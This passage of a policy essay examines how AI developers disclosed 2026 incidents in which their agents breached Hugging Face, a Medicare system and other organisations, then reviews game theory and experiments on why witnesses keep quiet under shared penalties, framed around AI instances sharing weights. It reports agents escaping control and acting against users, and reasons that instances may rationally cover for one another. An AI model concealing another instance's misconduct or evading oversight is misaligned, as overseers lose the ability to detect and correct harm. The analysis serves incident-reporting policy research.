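Governments responded to the late disclosures with inquiries. In August a coalition of 15 American states demanded transparency from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. On 16 November California became the first state to sue over the attacks.

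The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiry. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, some publicly available information and redacted copies of a few dozen letters and emails, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's account of the filing says OpenAI had by then publicly reported 27 such incidents, but cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested these claims.

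OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted by Broadband Breakfast, he cited the technical report, the outside review and the disclosure framework as evidence of openness.

The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, and the complaint's caption does not cite SB 53. Because a claim under the unfair competition law can be based on breaches of other statutes, the missing citation doesn't settle whether the state thinks OpenAI broke its reporting duty. The civil penalty is $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. The requested injunction could cost OpenAI far more, because it could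 let a judge control how the company tests and develops its models.

Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The government is also considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry it would welcome, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

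The most damaging number in California's complaint came from OpenAI. A company that had counted its incidents less carefully, or had never been asked, would have had no such figure to hand over. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that as long as reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

### Why developers may have waited

No executive or official quoted in these accounts said that a developer delayed a disclosure for fear of losing a model. This is weak evidence that none did, since a company with that motive would be unlikely to admit it. The timelines are more useful, but they fit several explanations.

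Late discovery accounts for most of the Hugging Face delay. OpenAI wrote to ask whether its own data was safe, which it would have had little reason to do if it had known its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took a week or more to realise what had happened after the first misbehaviour. But late discovery isn't always innocent, because a developer that expects to suffer for what it finds has a reason to look less hard.

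Kwon gave a different reason for the month's delay after OpenAI documented the Medicare breach, saying the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also cited a continuing investigation in July, when its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about Hugging Face. This is a respectable reason. Slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) show that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised at a workshop in May against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. METR accepts that a full investigation can take weeks or months, but says a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

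The timing of OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face weakens this explanation. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' role on the day it made the connection, long before it understood the whole attack, so it evidently could notify a victim on partial information. Kwon himself told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was better to do so.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident quickly and the Medicare one slowly, as a theory of concealment would predict, because discovery was more likely in the first case. Hugging Face was already investigating and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so the truth was very likely to come out. In the Medicare case, the victim suspected nothing. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age.

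But a security team with no interest in hiding anything might also have handled the Hugging Face attack first and let the Medicare breach wait. The Hugging Face attack was an emergency, with stolen credentials and agents active inside OpenAI's own systems. The Medicare breach was nearly two months old when OpenAI documented it, and was one finding in a search through an enormous backlog.

Legal advice probably also played some part. OpenAI used outside counsel in its response and hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to assist them. Companies in the United States often hire investigators through their lawyers, partly to keep the findings out of later lawsuits. It isn't known whether lawyers delayed any disclosure. If they did, this would be only partly an alternative to the theory that penalties discourage reporting, since lawyers advise silence because of what their client could lose. But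 those losses are usually damages and fines, which would exist even if no regulator ever withdrew a model.

Concern for reputation is harder to separate from the other motives. It would explain why a company might acknowledge an incident only after someone else had published it, as happened with the wiki and with Google's tests. Unclear duties would also explain this, because a developer with no obligation and no policy may fail to disclose an incident without ever deciding to stay silent. The faster disclosure in late September, days after OpenAI had adopted its framework, suggests that clear rules help. But by then several governments were asking questions, and keeping an incident quiet would have been riskier for the company than in June.

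### Disclosures that put models at risk

Some disclosures are hard to reconcile with a fear of model-wide penalties. OpenAI's July announcement named both the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage and GPT‑5.6 Sol, which the company was selling to customers, although it could have blamed the prototype alone. OpenAI says that within two days it had shut down all work on the prototype's family and locked up the weights, and that on 25 July it also stopped training and running models derived from the prototype. The company disclosed the attack and then imposed the kind of measure that is supposed to deter disclosure, though it gave up only a research tool and kept its product on the market.

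Anthropic's announcement is a stronger counterexample. One of the models it named was Mythos 5, which had gone offline in June because of the export controls. Exactly a month after the government lifted them, Anthropic disclosed that the same model had breached an outside organisation. It accepted the risk of disclosure even though it had recently seen how much a report about a model can harm the developer. It may have expected the victims or the testing vendor to speak up, or may have judged that a cover-up would be worse.

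Even the Medicare case is partial evidence against the view that developers conceal misconduct. OpenAI believed, or at least later agreed, that the victim might never have found out, but it sent the email anyway. The financial reason to stay silent was strongest in this case, yet it only delayed disclosure. By September, however, one more incident may have added little to OpenAI's losses, while another undisclosed incident would have looked terrible once investigators had subpoenas.

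The evidence from 2026 gives some support to the idea that developers disclose faster when they expect an incident to be discovered, but almost none to the narrower claim that they hold back for fear of losing a whole model. A test of that claim would compare similar incidents involving products and prototypes to see whether developers took longer to disclose the ones that put a product at risk. Eight incidents, with 13 of the 32 dates missing, are too few for that comparison.

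### Incidents missing from the table

The table can include only incidents that became public. If a developer discovered a breach in May 2026 and kept it hidden, the table would omit it, even though such a case would support the concealment theory. The table therefore can't show that developers usually disclose breaches.

Several figures suggest how much is missing from the public record. OpenAI had made 27 incidents public but admitted more than 80 to California, a gap of at least 53. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. In May, The Decoder reported, METR had used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 cases across the industry in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and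 outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. These counts are based on different definitions, so they cannot meaningfully be added together. An incident may also be missing from the public record because a notified organisation kept quiet for its own reasons, even if the developer did not conceal it from the people entitled to know.

The delays in the table are also biased toward short ones. The table includes an incident from June 2026 if the developer disclosed it after three months, but not if the developer will take two years to disclose it. The average delay will look shorter than it really is until developers have disclosed the slower cases.

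The number of rows also isn't a reliable way to rank developers, because it depends partly on how hard each one searched. OpenAI has four of the eight rows, which might mean that its agents misbehave more often, but it has also searched harder than most. According to Information Age, it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models go through about 50 petabytes of records for possible incidents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, and how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it looked. xAI has no rows, and the Future of Life Institute found no public sign in 2025 that xAI systematically shared incident data with the rest of the industry.

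## Why innocent members of a punished group may keep quiet

Under a collective sanction, an innocent witness bears the same penalty as the offender. The theory of how such witnesses choose was developed for people. Theorists disagree about whether shared penalties work, partly because these penalties can affect both whether people prevent misconduct and whether they report it.

### The witness's choice

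Suppose one member of a group breaks a rule and another member sees it. If the authority finds out, every member bears a penalty L. A witness who speaks therefore pays L for certain. If the witness says nothing, the authority may still find out by another route, with probability q, so silence costs qL on average. Silence is cheaper whenever

qL < L

which is true for any q below 1. With a penalty of 100 and a q of 0.2, speaking costs 100 and silence costs 20. A harsher penalty only widens the gap. At a penalty of 1,000, silence saves the witness 800 instead of 80.

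The witness faces the same calculation as the developer, but without a surcharge for concealment. An authority could add a surcharge for witnesses who kept quiet, but it would have to prove who knew about the misconduct. The witness's innocence doesn't change the calculation, because everyone in the group receives the same penalty. The calculation assumes that the witness cares about the penalty and nothing else. Whether AI instances care about penalties is an open question.

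If a second witness is certain to speak, the incident will come to light anyway (q is 1), and the first witness loses nothing by speaking too. It is therefore possible for everyone in a group to report, but if there is even a small chance that the incident would otherwise stay hidden, each witness does better by waiting.

Silence becomes riskier for a witness over time, as it does for a developer. If q is 0.2 in each of five rounds, the overall chance of discovery is again 67%. The expected loss from silence is then 0.67L, which is still less than the loss of L from reporting. Even over 20 rounds, when the chance of discovery is almost 99%, the expected loss from silence is slightly smaller, and any penalty also comes later.

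Repetition makes reporting worthwhile only if something else grows over time, such as the penalty or the harm to the witness. Suppose the authority increases the penalty by half when the group has allowed misconduct to continue. Staying silent for five rounds then leads to an average loss of 1.01L, slightly more than the loss of L from reporting at the start. The misconduct may also harm the witness directly. If a report would stop it, and five more rounds would harm the witness by more than a third of L, the witness should report it despite the penalty.

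Exempting the reporter from the penalty reverses the result. Speaking now costs only c, the trouble and resentment that a report brings, while silence still costs qL. The witness reports if

c < qL

If the penalty is 100 and q is 0.2, the witness will report as long as the trouble of reporting is less than 20, the product of the two. A harsher penalty raises that limit, so it now encourages reports.

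However, the exemption protects only the reporter. If the group has ten other members, a report saves the reporter an expected loss of 20 but raises each colleague's expected loss from 20 to 100, or by 800 in total. A witness who cares about each colleague's loss even a fortieth as much as their own gains nothing by reporting. An exemption that works well among strangers may therefore work badly among friends.

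### Prevention beforehand, silence afterwards

Before anyone has broken a rule, a shared penalty gives members a good reason to prevent violations. Suppose a member can cut the chance of a violation from 50% to 10% by watching a colleague. If the loss from the penalty (L) is 100 and the chance of discovery (q) is 0.2, the member's expected loss falls from 10 to 2, so watching is worth up to 8 in time and effort. But once a violation has happened, hiding it rather than reporting it reduces the same member's expected loss from 100 to 20, a saving of 80. The table shows how both savings change with the chance of discovery.

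| Chance that a hidden violation comes to light (q) | What prevention is worth to a member beforehand | What silence saves a member afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

Doubling the penalty would double every figure in the last two columns, so a harsher penalty strengthens the incentives to prevent misconduct and to hide it by the same proportion. Better outside detection strengthens the incentive to prevent misconduct while weakening the incentive to hide it. Unfortunately, authorities tend to resort to shared penalties when their own detection is poor.

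The two effects also make it hard to tell whether a shared penalty is working. Imagine a group that has 100 violations a year and reports 50 of them. After the authority introduces a shared penalty, the group has 60 violations and reports 10. The authority sees reported violations fall by 80%, but actual violations have fallen by only 40%, and 50 still go unreported each year.

A shared penalty may also make misconduct harder to prevent. One way to restrain a colleague is to threaten to report them, but the threat isn't very believable when reporting would hurt the person who made it as much as the offender. Members then have to rely on other means, such as persuasion or refusing to help. Each may also leave the watching to someone else, because everyone benefits from it while only the watcher bears the burden.

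Dillbary (2021) argues in *The Case Against Collective Liability* that group liability can undermine both benefits its defenders expect: that innocent members will monitor one another before any wrongdoing, and that they will share what they know after it. He argues that people who know who the culprit is may keep quiet, lie, or plot with others to lie. His examples include surgical teams held jointly liable for a misplaced sponge and families evicted because of one person's drug offence.

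### Silence to keep a colleague

Witnesses may have reasons to keep quiet even when the penalty falls on the offender alone. *Black sheep and walls of silence* (Muehlheusser and Roider, 2008) begins with a DaimlerChrysler test driver who tailgated a car on a German motorway in 2003. The other driver lost control, and she and her two-year-old daughter died in the crash. The court needed to know when the test driver had set out, but his colleagues claimed they couldn't remember. The court convicted him on the testimony of two motorists he had overtaken.

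Their theory has two players, an offender (the "black sheep") and an honest colleague, who go through the same four steps twice:

1. The black sheep decides whether to invite the colleague to work together.
2. The colleague accepts or declines.
3. If they work together, the black sheep decides how badly to misbehave, which benefits him and hurts the colleague.
4. The colleague decides whether to report him.

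The penalty is large enough to deter the black sheep if he is sure his colleague will report him, but he doesn't know what kind of colleague he has. A conscientious colleague gets some satisfaction from reporting and has nothing to lose by it. An opportunistic one gets the same satisfaction but finds reporting burdensome, so he would naturally report only serious misconduct.

In the second round neither player has a future to protect, so the colleague simply follows his inclination. In the first round, a report would suggest to the black sheep that his colleague is conscientious. The consequences depend on how much the black sheep values the partnership. If he would want it even without a chance to misbehave, a colleague with a reputation for reporting just makes him behave better. As long as conscientious colleagues are common enough, both kinds would report any misconduct, so none occurs.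 (This result also needs an assumption that the black sheep draws sensible conclusions from an unexpected report.)

If the black sheep joins only because he expects to get away with misconduct, he will drop a colleague he believes to be conscientious. Suppose the colleague gets 12 per round from the partnership and 2 from working alone, misconduct reduces his payoff by at most 5 per round, and reporting is worth 3 to him. If he reports in the first round, the black sheep drops him, so he gets 3 from the report and 2 from working alone in the second round. If he keeps quiet, he gets at least 7 in the second round. The colleague therefore does better by keeping quiet, even if he is conscientious and reporting does him no direct harm.

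Muehlheusser and Roider show that this kind of silence can protect even the worst misconduct available to the offender. It can also persist when most colleagues are conscientious, because a colleague who reports reveals which kind he is. A larger share of conscientious colleagues still helps somewhat, since it lowers the minimum level of misconduct compatible with silence. The honest colleague has to need the partnership more than the offender does, though, as when a new recruit is paired with a senior officer.

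The theory suggests anonymity as a remedy, since an offender who doesn't know who reported him can't retaliate. But anonymity doesn't protect a witness from a shared penalty, which follows from a report no matter who made it. A witness in a close-knit group that shares penalties may need both anonymity and an exemption from the penalty. These can conflict, because if everyone except one member is punished, the others can easily guess who reported.

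### Silence for fear of mistakes

In *Why Do Good Cops Defend Bad Cops?* (2004), Benoit and Dubra ask when a group has an interest in defending its bad members. In Muehlheusser and Roider's summary of the theory, police officers range from those who behave very badly to those with minor faults. A majority of them decides whether their union will defend every accused officer or honestly report everything it knows. A court then judges the accused officer.

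A court will learn to ignore a union that defends every officer, because the union's statements contain no information. The court then relies more on its prior opinion of police officers. If that opinion is high enough, even some fairly good officers prefer the union that defends everyone, because it reduces their own risk of a wrongful conviction. For example, suppose the court acquits when it has only its good opinion of the police to rely on, while a candid union would mistakenly incriminate one good officer in ten. A good officer who expects to be accused at some point would then prefer the union that defends everyone, even though it also protects bad officers.

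In this theory, no officer is punished for a colleague's offence, but good and bad officers face the same court, which can make mistakes. The group keeps quiet if a majority expects to be safer when the court learns less. Better evidence could change that, because officers who behave well have less to fear from a court that rarely convicts the innocent. The theory treats silence as a policy that the group adopts, and it doesn't explain why an individual officer would stick to it when tempted to speak.

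### Why permanent exclusion discourages honesty

*Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) studies communities that punish a cheat by refusing to deal with them. This punishment targets the offender, and the witness is also the victim. In the paper's theory, the victim may prefer to hide what happened and cheat someone else rather than warn others.

The simplest example has three players, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets at random times. When two players meet, they first tell each other about their past dealings, one after the other. They can leave things out but can't invent anything. Each then chooses a level of effort a, which lowers their own payoff by a² and raises their partner's by a + a². If both make the same effort, each has a net gain of a. A player who makes no effort while the partner works gains a + a².

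If Bob alone punishes Ann for cheating him, she will work only if the immediate gain from shirking is no greater than the value of their future dealings:

a + a² ≤ a + λa/r

The highest effort that this threat can sustain is λ/r, where λ is how often a pair meets and r is how quickly players discount the future. If λ and r are equal, the maximum is 1. It would rise to 2 if players had to tell the whole truth, because Ann would then lose Carol as well as Bob by cheating.

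But players can choose what to tell. Ann may meet Carol before Bob does and cheat her too, which makes cheating more attractive and lowers the sustainable effort to 1.25. Suppose Bob then meets Carol, who speaks first and clearly doesn't know about Ann's cheating. If Bob tells her, they both shun Ann forever, and he and Carol can sustain an effort of only 1, which is worth 2 to Bob, counting the future. If he says nothing, Carol makes an effort of 1.25, and he can shirk and take 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.8. Bob therefore hides Ann's cheating, and the threat that he will tell Carol no longer deters Ann.

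Bob does this because Ann's exclusion leaves him with less to lose by shirking. Before she cheated, he could have lost two partners, but now he can lose only Carol. Ali and Miller prove that this also happens in larger communities. If the punishment is permanent exclusion and players report voluntarily, no player can expect to do better than if each pair enforced cooperation on its own.

Forgiveness gives Bob something to lose again, because he can look forward to working with Ann once she is allowed back, and cheating Carol would delay that. In the version for larger groups, each offender returns to good standing at a separate random time. When λ and r are equal, temporary exclusion does better than permanent exclusion with as few as four players. If everyone returned at the same time, Bob would not risk still being excluded when Ann came back, and the scheme would lose its advantage.

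Even a short shared penalty gives a witness a reason to keep quiet. Shortening the penalty lowers L, but the witness still saves (1 − q)L by not reporting. Forgiveness helps in Ali and Miller's theory because the witness wants to deal with the offender again, so it would help less where members don't depend on one another.

They also find that permanent exclusion works if meetings are public and players can prove what happened at them. Everyone would then know that Ann and Bob had met, so refusing to show the record would look suspicious. If they could prove only when they met, Ann and Bob would both claim to have worked. In a later article, *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (2022), Ali and Miller found that the temptation to hide cheating limits trade when both sides can gain from cheating in the short run. When only one side can, honest communication does not limit trade, so a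 witness with nothing to gain from misconduct is easier to rely on.

A shared penalty is closer to another case Ali and Miller discuss, in which players are anonymous. If nobody can tell who cheated, the only way to punish the cheater is to punish everyone, and innocent players hesitate to start doing that. An authority that can't identify the offender is in the same situation.

### The case for groups as monitors

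The legal scholar Daryl Levinson gave the best-known defence of shared penalties in *Collective Sanctions* (2003). He argued that an authority may sensibly punish a group even if it doesn't consider the members jointly guilty, because they are in a good position to identify, monitor and control the person responsible. They already work or live together, and they can show disapproval of a colleague or exclude them without proving anything in court. If a colleague could prevent a violation for a tenth of what an inspector would have to spend, it makes sense to give the colleague a reason to act.

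This is consistent with the witness's calculation, because a group that is very good at preventing misconduct can still be very bad at reporting it. But members may not take the trouble to police one another, since each would rather leave it to the rest. Sociologists call this the second-order free-rider problem. The first-order problem is that each member would rather let others obey the rule.

Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that under collective sanctions, policing others is surprisingly robust compared with obeying the rule oneself. Suppose a member of a group of ten gains 5 by breaking a rule, and each violation brings every member an expected penalty of 3. The member still gains overall by breaking the rule, and also gains by stopping a colleague from breaking it, as long as the effort is equivalent to a loss of less than 3. A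 selfish member will therefore break the rule while stopping others from breaking it. If all ten members behave this way and succeed in stopping one another, the rule will hold even though none of them was willing to obey it. Heckathorn concludes that such hypocrisy may help cooperation get started.

The same pressure can also produce a norm of opposition, under which members punish informers instead of offenders. In the example, if all ten members break the rule openly, each gains 5 and loses 30. If all ten comply, each gains and loses nothing. If they all break the rule but hide it well enough that only a tenth as many violations are discovered, each gains 5 and loses 3. The group does better by hiding violations than by complying if it can enforce silence for less than 2 per member.

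Close-knit groups can probably enforce silence most easily, because their members have so much to lose from each other's disapproval. Under Levinson's argument, these are also the groups to use as monitors. A larger penalty can push them back towards compliance. If it doubled, members who broke the rule and hid it would gain 5 and lose 6. But they might respond by hiding violations more carefully, and if that halved the number discovered, they would again gain more than they lost. The outcome depends on whether the group can more easily stop misconduct or keep it secret.

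### What the authority already knows

Both sides can be right about the same penalty if they have different situations in mind. When a surgeon finds a sponge inside a patient, everyone knows somebody on the earlier surgical team made a mistake. If the authority punishes the whole team unless someone identifies the culprit, an innocent witness can avoid L by speaking, so the shared penalty encourages testimony. It has the opposite effect when nobody outside the team knows about the mistake, and when naming the culprit doesn't release the others. A model-wide penalty wouldn't end when someone identified the instance responsible, because the other instances run on the same weights.

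Even when the others can escape the penalty by naming the culprit, the culprit may be able to buy their silence. Suppose each member of a team of five loses 10 if nobody talks, but if someone names the culprit, only the culprit loses anything, and loses 100. The culprit could pay each of the other four 15 to keep quiet. Each of them would then be 5 better off than if they had named the culprit, and the culprit would lose 70 instead of 100. A promise to return the favour might work as well as money. A shared penalty can also encourage false accusations, because members who saw nothing can escape it by naming somebody, so the authority needs some way to check what they say.

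The case for groups as monitors also depends on a chance of discovery that the members don't control. If an authority can learn about misconduct only from the members, and they all keep quiet, the chance of discovery, q, is zero. The penalty then never falls on anyone, so it gives members no reason to prevent misconduct. A group can make up for an authority's inability to tell who was responsible, but the authority must still be able to detect misconduct without the members' help.

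## Reporting in human groups that are punished together

Experiments on people have mostly tested the two parts of this theory separately. Some measure whether people misbehave less when their whole group will be punished for it, while others measure whether witnesses report misconduct, usually when only the offender will be punished. None of the studies below both varied who was punished and measured reporting. The idea that shared penalties discourage innocent witnesses from reporting is therefore still mostly a theoretical prediction, though some of the studies provide indirect evidence about it.

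### Shared penalties and misconduct

In *Strike one hundred to educate one*, Chapkovski (2021) compared collective and individual penalties in a public goods game, a standard experiment in which players decide how much of their money to put into a shared project. Students at Columbia University played for 15 rounds in fixed groups of three, and each player received 20 tokens per round. Every token put into the project paid half a token to each member, so it earned the group 1.5 tokens but left the contributor half a token worse off.

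In each round, a computer had a one in three chance of checking the group's contributions. Under individual penalties, any player who had given 10 tokens or fewer lost 7 after a check. Under collective penalties, all three players lost 7 after a check if even one of them had given 10 or fewer. In some groups, members could also police one another by giving up tokens to take twice as many from another member.

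Collective penalties did no better than individual ones, and sometimes did worse. Chapkovski found no significant difference in average contributions when group members couldn't punish each other. When they could, players gave significantly less under collective penalties, and 36% fell short of the required amount, compared with 31% under individual penalties. This fits poorly with the theory that shared penalties work by making members monitor each other, because collective penalties compared worst in the groups that could punish free riders.

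However, both penalties were too small to make compliance profitable. Giving 11 tokens instead of none left a player 5.5 tokens worse off and avoided an expected penalty of only about 2.3 tokens (a third of 7). Under the collective rule, giving 11 tokens avoided the penalty only if both of the other players also gave enough. If each player has a 36% chance of falling short, independently of the others, both give enough 41% of the time, and the expected saving drops to about 1 token. A larger penalty might have produced a different result. The sample was also small, as the 1,620 contributions came from 108 players in 36 groups, or about nine groups for each of the four versions of the game.

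The experiment also gives some idea of how innocent members react. Contributions rose after a check that found nothing wrong and fell after one that led to a penalty. Under collective penalties, some players lost tokens even though they had given enough themselves. Chapkovski argues that this can discourage people who would otherwise cooperate, and players who considered their rule fair did contribute more. In the groups that could police themselves, women gave less under collective penalties than under individual ones (8 tokens instead of 12), while men gave more (15 instead of 10). Chapkovski hadn't set out to study this difference, and with so few groups it may be a coincidence.

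Chapkovski found few earlier experiments to compare with this one. In a game by Eric Dickson, one of five players could punish all the others together. This briefly and slightly increased cooperation when that player's interests matched the group's, and reduced it when they didn't. In a game about corruption, the threat of penalizing every official who had taken a bribe didn't stop individual officials from taking one.

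A larger study found a small advantage for collective penalties. In *The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty*, 702 people in the UK played five rounds of a tax evasion game online. Some faced a 30% chance of an audit. The risk of punishment raised compliance by 14.2 percentage points, and punishing the whole group of three instead of only the evader raised it by 5.6 points. A purely selfish player would have no reason to comply more under group punishment, so some players presumably disliked causing a loss to others. The two studies differ on which kind of penalty works better, but the choice made only a modest difference in both.

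Collective penalties look more useful when nobody can tell who is responsible. Chapkovski's experiment left out this reason for punishing a group, one of the main ones, because the computer could always identify which players had fallen short. Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring*, used a game in which players knew the group's total output but had only unreliable information about each person's contribution. Players could commit in advance to punishing the whole group if the total fell short of a target. They cooperated more under this arrangement than when there was no punishment or when they punished individuals based on the unreliable information.

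Schild's *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* describes four experiments on dishonesty that nobody could trace to an individual. They used the Mind Game, in which a player privately writes down a number, sees a random number on the screen, and gets money for claiming that the two match. No one can tell whether a particular player is lying, but researchers can estimate how many lied because they know how often real matches should occur. If the chance of a match is one in ten and 28 out of 100 players claim one, about 10 of them are probably telling the truth and about 18 are lying.

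The threat of collective punishment reduced dishonesty by roughly 40% compared with control conditions, which in the example would leave about 11 liars instead of 18. Schild notes that other studies have found effects of similar size for individual punishment. People with less honest personalities lied more, but collective punishment reduced lying among them too. It had a stronger effect on people who scored high on emotionality, a trait that may make them more concerned about harming others.

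*Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment* covers six studies with 11,020 participants in total. Two of them, set during the COVID-19 pandemic, asked people in Denmark whether the government should tighten restrictions on everyone if some citizens broke the rules. The answers show who supports collective punishment, but not whether it makes people obey.

Some of the effect may come from a penalty signalling how people should behave. Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues tested this in *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment* with 1,556 people playing a version of the Mind Game. One group played without punishment. Another knew that everyone would lose money if dishonesty in the group exceeded a certain level, although the loss was too small to offset what an individual could gain by lying. A third was told that the group was expected not to exceed that level,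 but faced no penalty.

The collective penalty reduced lying, but the stated expectation reduced it more. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threat may lead people to calculate what they can get away with, which partly cancels out its moral message. If so, an authority may get some of the benefit of a collective penalty by stating its expectations clearly, which wouldn't give witnesses a reason to keep quiet.

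These experiments provide little evidence about how witnesses behave, though. Players in the Mind Game can't see each other lie, and Chapkovski's computer identified who had fallen short without anyone reporting it. A penalty that encouraged people to cover for each other could have looked just as successful.

### Harsh penalties and reports

*Honor Among Students* (Clayton, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Virginia, tested how the severity of a penalty affects whether witnesses report cheating. Students memorised a passage of literature, then took a quiz on it. The instructions threatened cheats with a low, medium or severe punishment. Another student in the room, secretly working with the experimenter, blatantly cheated with a phone. Participants reported the cheating more often when the threatened punishment was low than when it was severe.

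This penalty was harsh, but it fell only on the cheat. The result suggests that concern for the offender can keep witnesses quiet even when they face no penalty themselves. A shared penalty would add the witness's own loss to that concern. However, Clayton measured only reporting. The cheat had been told to cheat whatever the punishment was, so the experiment couldn't show how many people a severe punishment would deter from cheating.

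A 2023 laboratory experiment with 354 students in Jena and Munich measured misconduct and reporting. The students played ten rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, a player could take a safe 100 points or choose a risky option that normally paid 150. Every risky choice added a 0.3% chance that all three players would lose all their earnings. This shared loss represented the damage to a company and its staff when outsiders discover misconduct. It applied in every version of the game. In some groups, players could also pay 10 points to report a colleague's risky choice anonymously.

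The original version had a mild penalty, a 50% chance that a reported offender would lose the extra 50 points. Witnesses reported only 71 of 651 risky choices, or 11%. The researchers then ran a harsher version with 60 more students, where a reported offender always ended the round with only 25 points. Witnesses reported 19 of 44 risky choices, or 43%, and risky choices fell from 56% of all choices to 7%.

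The incentives explain much of this difference. Under the mild penalty, an offender who was reported still got at least 100 points, the same as the safe option gave, so a report did little to deter misconduct. Under the harsh penalty, the risky option earned more on average than the safe one only if the chance of a report was below 40%. Witnesses reported 43% of the time, just often enough to make misconduct unprofitable.

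Unreported misconduct fell from about half of all choices to 4%, and witnesses became four times as likely to report what they saw. The number of reports per group still fell by about half, so an authority that only counted reports might have wrongly concluded that witnesses had become more reluctant to report.

A reporting system with mild penalties may lead to more misconduct than no reporting system. Players chose the risky option 56% of the time when colleagues could report them under the mild penalty, compared with 42% when nobody could report them and offenders always kept the extra points. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers suggest that people feel less guilty about misconduct once it carries an official penalty, and are more willing to misbehave if that penalty is mild.

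Several differences between the studies could explain why severity discouraged reports in Virginia but encouraged them in Germany. The German researchers made the penalty certain as well as larger, and either change could have encouraged reports. The risky choices in Germany also threatened the witnesses' own earnings, whereas cheating in a quiz may not harm anyone else in the room. Finally, the harshest penalty in Germany cost an anonymous player only 1.25 euros, while a student in Virginia who reported the cheat under the severe condition could expect to get a real person into serious trouble.

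Both results would make sense if witnesses want their reports to have some effect but don't want to ruin anyone. Reporting would then rise as a penalty grew from trivial to meaningful, and fall once the penalty seemed excessive. For example, employees might be more willing to report a colleague who would lose a bonus than one who would get only a warning, but less willing if the colleague would be fired. Neither experiment tested such a wide range of penalties, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

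### Loyalty and the place of the wrongdoer

Laboratory groups are usually made up of strangers. Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, studied real decisions by US government employees, who often had to keep working with the people they reported. They used a 2010 survey with 42,020 valid responses. Their main analysis covered 2,901 people who had learned of illegal or wasteful activity by another government employee in the previous year. Of these, 54% had reported it to someone with the authority to act.

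Bergemann and Aven compared cases inside and outside the witness's own workgroup. They also measured how cohesive the workgroup was by how strongly the witness agreed that it had "a spirit of cooperation and teamwork". The table shows the estimated share of witnesses who reported.

| Where the wrongdoer worked | Least cohesive workgroups | Most cohesive workgroups |
|---|---|---|
| In the witness's workgroup | 61% | 48% |
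| Outside it | 42% | 59% |

Bergemann and Aven think people in close-knit groups want to protect their colleagues and the group's reputation. When the wrongdoer is an outsider, those colleagues can support the witness against retaliation. Cohesion seems to affect whom people report more than how often they report. About 51% of the cases involved someone in the witness's workgroup. If that share is the same at every level of cohesion, the overall reporting rate is about 52% in the least cohesive groups and 53% in the most cohesive ones.

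The survey measured cohesion after the witnesses had decided whether to report, so reporting might have damaged the group's cohesion, rather than cohesion affecting the decision to report. The pattern remained when Bergemann and Aven left out people who had experienced a bad reaction to their report, and when they separately examined those who had stayed anonymous. It also appeared when 33,755 respondents said how likely they would be to report various kinds of wrongdoer, and in an experiment in which 294 workers read about an imaginary workplace. The experiment is better evidence that cohesion affects what people intend to do, because the researchers randomly assigned both the team's cohesion and the wrongdoer's place.

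Bergemann and Aven's figures suggest that an authority that relies on a close-knit group to police itself will find witnesses less willing to report one another, although they didn't study any formal penalty on the group. A shared penalty might even make the group more cohesive by giving its members a common bad experience. Chapkovski mentions this possibility as a reason to expect members to turn against offenders, but they might do so in private and still refuse to tell the authority.

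The scope of a penalty may also affect whom a witness wants to protect. If a whole agency would lose its funding because of one employee's fraud, a witness in another workgroup would have something to lose by reporting it. Colleagues might also be less supportive of a report that threatened their own jobs. Such a penalty might lower the relatively high reporting rate for outsiders.

People can have reasons other than loyalty to keep quiet about a member of their own group. *Omertà in intragroup cheating* (Rullo, Presaghi and colleagues, 2023) describes two online experiments with 103 and 212 participants from the UK. Each participant played an investment game with two partners, who appeared to be either British or foreign but were simulated by a computer. After a fake technical fault, participants had to enter their winnings themselves and could exaggerate them. They then saw that one partner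 had done so and had boasted about it in a chat message. They could report this to the researchers in the chat or in a comments box.

In the first experiment, 8% of participants told the researchers about a British cheat and 28% about a foreign one. But participants had also cheated far more often themselves when their partners were British (74%) than when their partners were foreign (2%). In the second experiment, Rullo and colleagues gave only some participants the chance to cheat.

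| Participants in the second experiment | Reported a British cheat | Reported a foreign cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Could cheat themselves | 5% | 21% |
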